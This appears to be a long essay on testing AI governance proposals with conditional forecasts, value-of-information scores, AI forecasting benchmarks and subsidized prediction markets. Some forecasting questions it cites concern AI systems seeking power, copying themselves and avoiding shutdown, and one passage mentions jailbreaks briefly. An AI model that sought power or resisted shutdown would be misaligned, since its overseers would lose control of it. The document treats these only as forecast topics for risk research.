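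A question's value depends on whose forecasts are used. Suppose the critic accepts the supporter's estimates for the end of each branch but keeps the earlier forecasts of 10% for question 1 and 15% for question 2. The combined question is then worth only about 1.2% of the critic's maximum, because the critic is already nearly sure that the answer is no.

### Questions from expert interviews

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test whether interviews with experts produce better questions than forecasting websites do. Their distant outcome was that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each.

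The interviewer asked each expert for the probability of the distant outcome, then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would greatly raise that probability. The expert chose the best event and estimated the probability of the outcome if that event happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000. A separate team turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, so the experts didn't have to write resolution rules. The team also adjusted thresholds so the answers wouldn't be too easy to guess.

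Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings, among other criteria, to select a shorter list, on which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question. They rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, although only seven of the eight rated most of the popular ones. Eleven experts each rated a random selection from the shorter list. The experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

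This table gives the average percentage of maximum value for some of the questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
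| By 2050, developers try to disable a costly AI system because it has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts judge that a pathogen able to threaten human extinction is possible and will be cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 (from Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

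The full wordings are much more exact. The question about exclusion from bank accounts and elections would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 1% of the population from their financial assets for a year, or at least 5% of voting-age citizens from a national election. For the pathogen question, 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists would have to agree that such a pathogen is or will be possible within 70 years, and 30% would have to agree that it could be made for under $5 million.

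According to the superforecasters, nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. For questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025; a difference this large would be unlikely if the two sets were equally informative). For later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

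There are several reasons not to take the factor of nine at face value. One rater accounts for most of the top score among the 2030 questions. This rater gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The resulting score is 25% of the rater's maximum, while the other seven raters' scores average about 0.5% of theirs.

The comparison was also uneven because most of the interview questions had passed a filter for informativeness, while the researchers chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. To check the filter, they included two interview questions drawn at random from those that had scored poorly. These averaged 0.14%, about the same as the website questions' 0.12%. Much of the advantage may therefore come from rating many questions and keeping the best, which a website could do without interviewing anyone. But the filter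 was imperfect, since the experts ranked one of the two rejected questions, about AI systems buying goods on their own, second among the 2030 questions.

Above all, the measure records what people expect to learn. Nobody yet knows whether the raters will change their forecasts as they said they would, or whether those changes would be right. Two of the superforecasters substantially raised their overall risk estimates within about a year of the main survey, one from 1% to 4.2%.

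McCaslin and colleagues describe the labour required as the method's main practical drawback. They needed more than 20 interviews, a team of question writers and several rounds of surveys, and the experts were much keener to suggest questions than to rate them. For later projects, they recommend shorter interviews with one or two questions each, and suggest that language models or paid volunteers could do some of the writing and filtering. They also regretted not asking interviewees how likely their chosen events were. Many had proposed dramatic events whose low probability reduced the questions' value of information.

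For most governance plans, a simpler version would be enough. The supporter and the critic could each propose ten questions, take a minute to score each other's lists, and write full rules only for the three or four questions with the highest scores.

### What two opposing camps would learn by 2030

A supporter and a critic need questions that inform them both, and such questions seem to be rare. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 sceptics about AI risk, including nine superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned experts spent a median of 31. Participants argued on a forum, held one-to-one video calls in which each person summarised the other's view, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change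 somebody's mind.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers' response to recent AI progress. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in a final survey each side described the other's best arguments well.

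The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

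Several of the other questions concerned governance. All the figures below are medians.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens | Concerned group's risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| An intergovernmental AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22% |
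| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 22% |

The two sides were 70 points apart on compulsory testing, yet the answer would change neither median participant's view of the risk. A critic and a supporter could spend months on such a question, and one of them would score very well, without either learning anything about their main disagreement. A pause would matter far more to the concerned group, but they thought it unlikely. The body that includes both countries, which is closest to the Manchester Compact, was worth 0.7% of the maximum to the concerned group and 0.03% to the sceptics.

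For each side, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from a rise in superforecasters' estimates, and the concerned group from a fall in prominent alignment researchers' estimates. Otherwise, the two groups' top five questions had nothing in common. The concerned group mostly chose questions about alignment, while the sceptics preferred evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power.

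The same answer to a question can move two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. In the conditional trees study, experts thought extinction more likely if nobody had built a capable, aligned AI system by 2070, while superforecasters thought it less likely, perhaps because they took the condition to mean that nobody had built a very capable system at all.

The sceptics must also expect large changes of mind to be rare, because a person's current forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later. Someone who now says 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to their forecast ever reaching 1%.

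The two camps were closer over longer periods. They gave chances of 90% and 88% that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. However, the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived.

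Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project disagreed about what to conclude. One thought that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics could point to the past. Another replied that if an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't strong enough to overcome the usual doubts about long arguments. Those forecasters' records on AI in particular may differ from their overall records.

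*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, December 2025) reports two studies of this kind by the institute's researchers. In both, the two sides largely kept their long-term estimates. The first result is therefore less likely to have been peculiar to one group of 22 people, although both studies were about AI risk and the same research group ran them.

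### Waiting for the 2030 answers

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions close in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues also expected the first answers to their questions then. They labelled one of their 75 questions 2026 and four 2027, but the rules for two of those four set a 2030 deadline. The 2026 question requires two of three things: three academic reviews written solely by AI in reasonably prominent journals, three commercial apps written solely by AI, and a survey in which most leading mechanical engineering authors say they couldn't do their current research without AI. The apps are probably the easiest condition to meet by December 2026, though someone would have to show that no human had helped. Someone would also have to run the survey for it to count.

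The question about compulsory testing in the United States also remains open, since the framework in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary.

Early results would make forecasters who gave high probabilities look better than they deserve. A question about whether something happens by 2030 can resolve yes at any time before then, but it normally can't resolve no until the deadline, so nearly all the questions resolved by 2028 would be yes. A fair comparison has to wait for the deadline or include the questions that are still open.

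Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the final question and four of the study's indicators. It also has pairs of questions on the risk of extinction if an indicator event happens and if it doesn't, so people can compare their own trees with other forecasters' before any of the answers are known.

### Critiques that rest on different worldviews

The supporter and the critic can check whether a question is a crux by comparing their estimates at the end of each branch. If the critic accepts the supporter's estimates there, they disagree only about what governments will do, and the critic's overall forecast for the compact is about 20%, against the supporter's 30%. Learning what governments do would then nearly remove the disagreement. If both governments endorse the compact and publish reports, both forecasts would move to 60%. Otherwise, the critic's would be about 19%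 and the supporter's about 20.5%.

But suppose the critic believes that rival states never give up a military advantage because of a declaration, and puts the chance of success at 5% on every branch. Then no answer to questions 1 and 2 would change the critic's mind. The gap between the parties is currently 25 points. It would grow to 55 after a yes and shrink to about 15 after a no, and by the supporter's probabilities, it would still average 25. Even if the critic won both near-term questions, the supporter would have no reason to accept the claim about rival states.

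Rosenberg and colleagues' "value of discrimination" measures how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce disagreement, and it is negative if the answer is expected to increase it. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to find any single question that would bring them much closer. If they agreed on what each answer meant and roughly how likely it was, their overall forecasts would already be similar.

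Each party in this position can still choose the question that would most change their own forecast, even if the answer wouldn't change the other's. The critic might ask whether China and the United States will comply with any agreement that limits a military use of AI, and the supporter might ask whether governments will act on the first incident reports. They can also look for questions that resolve later. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, the experts judged questions for 2040 to 2070 to be about nine times as informative as those for 2030, although the superforecasters saw little difference. If neither party can name a question whose answer would change their forecast before 2035, they should record this beside the critique, so that nobody treats a score on questions 1 and 2 as a judgment of the deeper objection.

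## Asking people and AI systems for conditional forecasts

So far the supporter and the critic have supplied every probability about the Manchester Compact themselves. They can also ask people with no stake in the plan, or AI systems, which now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best humans. Most objections about a step's effects require a pair of forecasts, one assuming governments take the step and one assuming they don't. Forecasters often give pairs that contradict their other beliefs.

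### Eliciting a pair and checking it

Take the critic's worry that the compact would make AI companies more secretive. The question is whether the five largest developers will publish fewer accounts of their own safety failures in 2028 than in 2026. Each forecaster gives four probabilities, in this order:

1. that the developers will publish fewer accounts, with no mention of the compact;
2. that the United States and China will both endorse the compact by the end of 2027;
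3. that the developers will publish fewer accounts if both countries endorse it;
4. that they will publish fewer accounts if the two countries don't both endorse it.

The overall forecast comes first so that thinking about the compact doesn't influence it. It then serves as a check on the other three. Writing A for the endorsement and B for fewer accounts, the law of total probability states that

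P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

This is the same sum as adding across the branches of a forecast tree. The answers below are invented.

| | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries endorse | 40% | 10% |
| Fewer accounts if they do | 30% | 50% |
| Fewer accounts if they don't | 45% | 45% |
| Overall forecast implied by these | 39% | 45.5% |
| Overall forecast stated at the start | 40% | 55% |

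The supporter's answers are consistent to within rounding, but the critic's aren't. Changing the chance of endorsement wouldn't fix this, because an overall forecast is a weighted average of the two conditional ones and has to lie between them. The critic's 55% is above both, so at least one of the three forecasts must be wrong. The critic decides that the 55% came from a general impression of corporate secrecy, while the conditional forecasts took more thought, and lowers the overall forecast to 45%.

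The check is weaker when the two conditional forecasts are close together. Rearranging the formula gives the chance of endorsement that a forecaster's other answers imply:

P(A) = [P(B) − P(B given not A)] / [P(B given A) − P(B given not A)]

With the critic's conditional forecasts of 50% and 45%, an overall forecast of 46% implies a 20% chance of endorsement, and an overall forecast of 47% implies a 40% chance. Nobody can judge corporate secrecy to the nearest percentage point, so the formula can detect only large errors in this case.

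Another way to elicit a pair is to ask for the probability of every combination of answers. The critic would give 5% to endorsement with fewer accounts, 5% to endorsement without fewer accounts, 40.5% to fewer accounts without endorsement, and 49.5% to neither. Four probabilities that add up to 100% can't contradict one another, but when the condition is unlikely, small errors in them can change the conditional forecast a lot. If the critic gave 6% and 4% to the first two combinations instead of 5% each, the forecast of fewer accounts given endorsement would rise from 50% to 60%.

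*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) used combinations like these to test AI systems on pairs of events. For the human forecasters, it calculated the combined probabilities by assuming that the two events were independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. The comparison therefore couldn't show how good people are at conditional forecasting.

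Each forecaster's answers should be checked for coherence before anyone combines them, because a group's medians can contradict one another even when each person's answers are coherent, as with the premises of Carlsmith's argument.

Only one forecast in each pair can be scored, because only one of the two conditions will occur. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* describes a set of forecasts that Open Philanthropy paid for in 2020. They covered five American indicators, including GDP and total COVID deaths, both if Donald Trump won that year's election and if he didn't. Trump lost, so nobody could score the forecasts that assumed he would win.

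This affects how much forecasters gain by being honest. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that a proper scoring rule stays proper for conditional forecasts, but honesty is better than every alternative only if the condition might happen. The incentive also shrinks as the condition becomes less likely. If the critic believes secrecy under the compact has a 50% chance but announces 80%, the exaggeration would add 0.09 to the expected Brier score of an ordinary forecast. Here it adds only 0.009, because the critic gives endorsement a 10% chance.

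### Experts, generalists and AI systems

An expert in Chinese diplomacy knows what "endorse" has meant in earlier communiqués, while a skilled generalist may know less about China but more about how often governments meet deadlines. The best evidence on which of them to ask comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 existential risk tournament, whose 169 participants were superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviewed the 38 questions, out of 172, that resolved first. On these short-run questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

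Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Someone testing a plan would therefore do better to ask several people, both experts and generalists, than to search for the best forecaster.

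Forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. If an outside forecaster does very well on the compact's 2027 questions, that's a reason to trust their answers to similar questions, but only weak evidence that they're right about whether governments can control AI in 2035.

A forecast from human superforecasters can also cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, while FutureSearch offers an AI forecast in about ten minutes for a few dollars. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%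 and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. All three may be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know before 2040. At $8 a forecast, four probabilities for each of twenty objections to a plan would cost $640.

### A workshop on hardware policies

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development, held a two-day workshop that used paired forecasts to compare policies. The roughly 20 participants included experts in AI or AI policy and Pro Forecasters, who have some of the best records on Metaculus.

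The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI advanced, how many developers led the field, and whether companies and countries cooperated. The experts listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The group then identified American policies and joint actions by AI companies that might affect the top twenty or so developments, and wrote forecasting questions about them. A mixed team of five or six experts and forecasters answered each question.

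In one pair, on AI hardware policies, the median chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% with the policies and 68% without them. A developer counted if it had done a training run within a factor of ten of the computing power used for the first transformative AI, AI that changes society on a very large scale.

The 17-point gap is a forecast of what hardware policies would do to the industry, which is more specific than most published arguments about them. But with only five or six answers, the median depends on one or two people, and Metaculus described the forecasts as having only low to moderate resilience. The question would also be hard to resolve, because someone would have to build transformative AI and then reveal how much computing power it took. Supporters of hardware policies would also have to show that having fewer leading developers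 would make the world safer, since governments could monitor a handful of companies more easily but those companies would have more power.

The workshop's definition of a "moderate catastrophe" was easier to check. A disaster counted if a head of state, senior minister or national security adviser from a permanent member of the UN Security Council publicly expressed concern about it. But politicians express concern about many disasters, so the definition could be too broad.

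### The biological risk study

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise on whether AI could help people cause epidemics, and whether safeguards would prevent it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalists. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached some capability, and for further scenarios with safeguards. These are some of the experts' medians:

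| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would have to keep their leading models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Companies that make DNA would have to screen their customers and orders. Judging by their median forecasts, the experts expected these measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

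The first two rows also show how unlikely the experts thought the capability was. A forecaster who gives 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall can't give the capability more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Strictly, this limit applies to one person's two forecasts, not to two medians. Most participants didn't expect a model to match the top team of virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

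The experts were badly wrong about when the condition would be met, but their conditional forecast may still be right. An expert who stands by that forecast should now put the risk near 1.5%. One who still thinks the risk is 0.3% has to lower the conditional forecast and conclude that the test measures something less dangerous than they had assumed.

The study will be difficult to score because every figure in the table is consistent with no such epidemic happening in 2028. The institute therefore also asked forecasters to predict the results of a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, which gave randomly selected participants access to large language models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology.

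After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. In the institute's debates on AI risk, participants' views had converged very little after months of argument. Having an experiment to discuss may have helped the biologists converge, though some of them may just have moved towards the group.

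### AI forecasters on ordinary and conditional questions

AI forecasting has improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests forecasters on market prices, conflicts, elections and other events whose outcomes are not yet known. In October 2025 superforecasters still led it with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best AI model, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

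Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters had made in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute lists the same limitation.

Live contests avoid this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Metaculus also compares a team of its Pro Forecasters with a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the humans' average lead in each round:

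| Round | Humans' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), and four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 trailed the humans by 12 points. Someone using AI to test a plan should therefore combine only a few systems with good records.

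These results may not apply to questions about governance plans. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants to its main leaderboard can see the current market forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the leading model in 2025, mostly copied that forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market forecast they were given. Most objections to a plan have no market forecast to copy. ForecastBench's other questions don't have one either, and AI systems matched superforecasters on those in May 2026. But those questions are about regularly published statistics with plenty of past data, and the Manchester Compact has no past data.

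Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute expects results from a new benchmark within a few months. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) have already built one from a strategy game that they can replay with a single change.

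AI systems also have trouble with policies that backfire. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested them on policies whose effects researchers had already measured. They were right 69% of the time when the effect could have gone either way, but only 39% of the time on fines at daycare centres, a famous case in which charging parents for late pick-ups made more of them late. The critic's claim that compulsory reporting would make companies more secretive also predicts that a policy will backfire. If an AI forecaster rates that claim unlikely, the critic has some reason to ask for a human opinion too.

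FutureSearch sells conditional forecasts despite these difficulties. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that the system produces both forecasts together, so that they stay consistent, and gives one explanation for the two. If the forecasts are nearly the same, the condition probably doesn't matter much to the outcome, which is useful to know about a step in a plan, provided the system understood the condition. Because the system is designed to make the two forecasts consistent, their consistency is little evidence of accuracy. A better check is to ask for the overall forecast in a separate session, before the system has seen the condition, and compare it with the pair using the law of total probability.

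The supporter and the critic should also agree on the exact prompt and keep a copy. If each writes their own, the answers may differ because of the background information each chose to include.

### Forecasting AI progress itself

Many objections to governance plans depend on how fast AI will advance, and forecasters have a poor record on this. The 2022 tournament included questions about three tests of AI: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects; and QuALITY, which tests reading of long passages. Another question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

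| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Yet both were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were, and green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. The experts' advantage on the four AI questions is a reason to include AI specialists when an objection depends on AI progress, even though the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament.

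Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Alexander cites an example from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize.

This miss alone would prove little. General progress in AI drives all five misses, so together they are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. Alexander notes that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. Still, every error described here, including the one about the virology test, was in the same direction.

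Better AI models may not correct this. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but might suddenly change course, using examples from finance and epidemiology. AI progress may well behave similarly, since it has been accelerating and a chip shortage or a government order could interrupt it.

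The supporter and the critic can limit the damage by asking forecasters about AI progress separately. In an invented example, question 1 is whether the United States and China will both endorse the compact. An outside forecaster puts the chance at 40% if AI can do the work of the best human researchers before the summit, and 15% if it can't. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will get that far, so the overall forecast is 20%. If later evidence raises that chance to 60%, the supporter and the critic can use the same two conditional forecasts to update the overall forecast to 30% without going back to the forecaster.

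## Running a prediction market when few people trade

A panel gives its forecasts on one day, so the supporter and the critic have to ask it again when the news changes. A prediction market updates its estimate, the market price, whenever somebody trades. Few people trade on AI governance questions, so anyone who wants a useful price usually has to subsidize trading.

### When to choose a market over a panel

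A panel works well when the organiser knows whom to ask. A proper scoring rule can get an honest probability from one expert alone, which an ordinary market can't do. Robin Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) points out that if one person knows something about an event and the others know that they are uninformed, nobody will bet against that person, and the price reveals nothing.

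A market works better than a panel when knowledge is scattered among people the organiser can't identify. A panel's median gives a diplomat who has seen the draft text the same weight as somebody who is guessing. In a market, people who think they know more can bet more, and they lose money if they are wrong. Question 1, on whether the United States and China will both endorse the Manchester Compact, suits a market well because diplomats, journalists and lobbyists will each learn different things during 2027, and the price could respond within hours. The claim that the compact would make companies secretive suits a panel better, because assessing it depends more on reasoning than on news.

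A market may improve accuracy only slightly. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) cites a comparison in which Manifold's play-money markets had slightly worse Brier scores than Metaculus' forecasts. A market price also comes without an explanation, and the critic may care more about a panel's reasons than about its forecast.

### Building a conditional market

In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson starts by splitting a dollar into contracts that together always pay a dollar. His example has four contracts, one for each combination of war or no war and moving troops or not. Their prices give the probability of war if the troops move and if they stay.

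The compact needs only three contracts because question 2, on whether both governments will publish incident reports, is void unless both endorse the text. The prices are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from the parties' earlier probabilities.

| Contract | Price | Worth to the supporter | Worth to the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if both endorse and both publish | 10¢ | 24¢ | 1.5¢ |
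| $1 if both endorse but at least one doesn't publish | 15¢ | 16¢ | 8.5¢ |
| $1 if they don't both endorse | 75¢ | 60¢ | 90¢ |

The market's probability that both governments will publish if both endorse is 10/(10 + 15), or 40%. The supporter thinks it is 60% and wants to bet on that without betting on whether both will endorse. The supporter pays $2 for two complete sets, then swaps the two contracts of the second kind, worth 30 cents together, for three more of the first kind. The supporter now holds five contracts that pay if both governments endorse and publish, and two that pay if the governments don't both endorse.

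If both countries endorse and publish, the supporter receives $5. If both endorse but one doesn't publish, the supporter receives nothing. If they don't both endorse, the supporter gets the $2 back. This is the same as buying five called-off bets at 40 cents each, except that the contracts themselves pay the refund, so nobody has to cancel the bets.

The number of possible conditional bets grows quickly with the number of events. Twenty events give 380 probabilities of one event given another, and two traders can trade only if they choose the same one at the same time.

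### Where the trading goes

Monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading prediction market exchanges, rose from $26 billion in May to $53 billion in July, according to *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). Most of the growth came from sport. In January, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%* (UA.News) reports that by November, sport and parlays, which are bets that combine several outcomes, were about 85% of Kalshi's volume, while finance and economics together were under 1%.

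The totals also overstate how much money people risk. Sports Illustrated's *Kalshi Just Hit a Record $14.8 Billion in April* explains that when someone stakes $1 on a parlay that could win $99, Kalshi counts $100 of volume.

Trading outside sport isn't always on important questions. One Polymarket question on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week attracted $686,000. Astral Codex Ten would rather see questions such as whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Many such questions take years to resolve, depend on a condition, or are hard to resolve at all.

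Manifold has many markets on AI, but they are tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi studied 817 Manifold markets in 2023 and 2024, many of them about AI. The average market had 27 traders and a volume of 1,879 units of play money, enough for a charitable donation of about $19. The sample left out the smallest markets and those whose prices were most expensive to move.

Thin markets tend to stay thin. Chen and Pennock's *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which few people want to trade because few others are trading. Someone who posts an offer in an empty market reveals their opinion with little chance of getting a trade. If news breaks while the offer is waiting, a faster trader will accept it at the old price.

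A more basic problem is that one trader's profit is another's loss, so people who trade only for profit should wonder why anyone would take the other side. Sports fans bet for fun, and some businesses trade as insurance. UA.News mentions a recycling company that used Kalshi in November to protect itself against changes in cardboard prices. Few people would bet on the wording of a G20 declaration for fun or as insurance.

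Government funding hasn't always attracted many traders. From 2011 to 2013, the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded DAGGRE, a prediction market on foreign events. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that DAGGRE had about 300 users a month for roughly 100 questions at a time. The project paid its users, but not for accurate forecasts.

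### Paying a program to trade

Hanson's remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. A sponsor covers its losses. Let y and n be the numbers of yes and no shares that traders hold, where each share pays $1 if it turns out to be right. The program keeps track of a cost function:

C(y, n) = b ln (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a very small number of yes shares is

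Price of yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The sponsor chooses b. The larger b is, the more shares a trader must buy to move the price. Suppose b is $1,000 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50%. A trader who wants to raise the price to 80% can calculate the cost as follows.

- At the start, C = 1,000 ln 2 = $693.
- At a price of 80%, e^(y/1,000) must equal 4, so the trader needs 1,000 ln 4 = 1,386 yes shares.
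- C is then 1,000 ln 5 = $1,609.
- The trader pays $1,609 − $693 = $916, or about 66 cents a share.

If the answer is yes, the shares pay $1,386 and the trader makes $470. If it is no, the trader loses $916.

If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most $693, however many people trade. When traders buy very many yes shares, C is almost equal to y, so they have paid about y − $693 and will receive y if the answer is yes. If the market opened at 25%, halfway between the supporter's 40% and the critic's 10%, the sponsor could lose up to $1,386 if the answer is yes but only $288 if it is no.

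The trader's profit is also b times the improvement in the logarithmic score. Raising the forecast from 50% to 80% improves that score by 0.470 if the answer is yes and worsens it by 0.916 if it is no. Each trader is therefore paid for improving on the previous trader's forecast. If only one person trades, they face an ordinary proper scoring rule, and the market still records their forecast. The supporter and the critic could therefore combine the two methods by asking a panel for forecasts first and then letting its members trade.

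One program can handle all three of the compact's contracts. If their prices start equal, its maximum loss with the same b is 1,000 ln 3, or $1,099. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proved that a bet on an outcome given a condition does not change the probability of the condition, and that only the logarithmic rule has this property. The critic can therefore bet against the incident reports without lowering the market's probability of the endorsement.

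The essay *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests treating b as what the sponsor will pay for information, and setting it by how important the question is. The last column below gives the expected profit of a trader who knows the true probability is 60% and raises the price from 50% to 60%.

| b | Sponsor's maximum loss | Cost of moving the price from 50% to 80% | Expected profit from correcting 50% to 60% |
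|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $69 | $92 | $2 |
| $1,000 | $693 | $916 | $20 |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | $9,163 | $201 |

An $8 AI forecast could pay for itself in the second market but not in the first. None of the three markets would cover the cost of a $10,000 forecast from human superforecasters. A subsidy of this size mostly rewards people for sharing what they already know or could find out cheaply.

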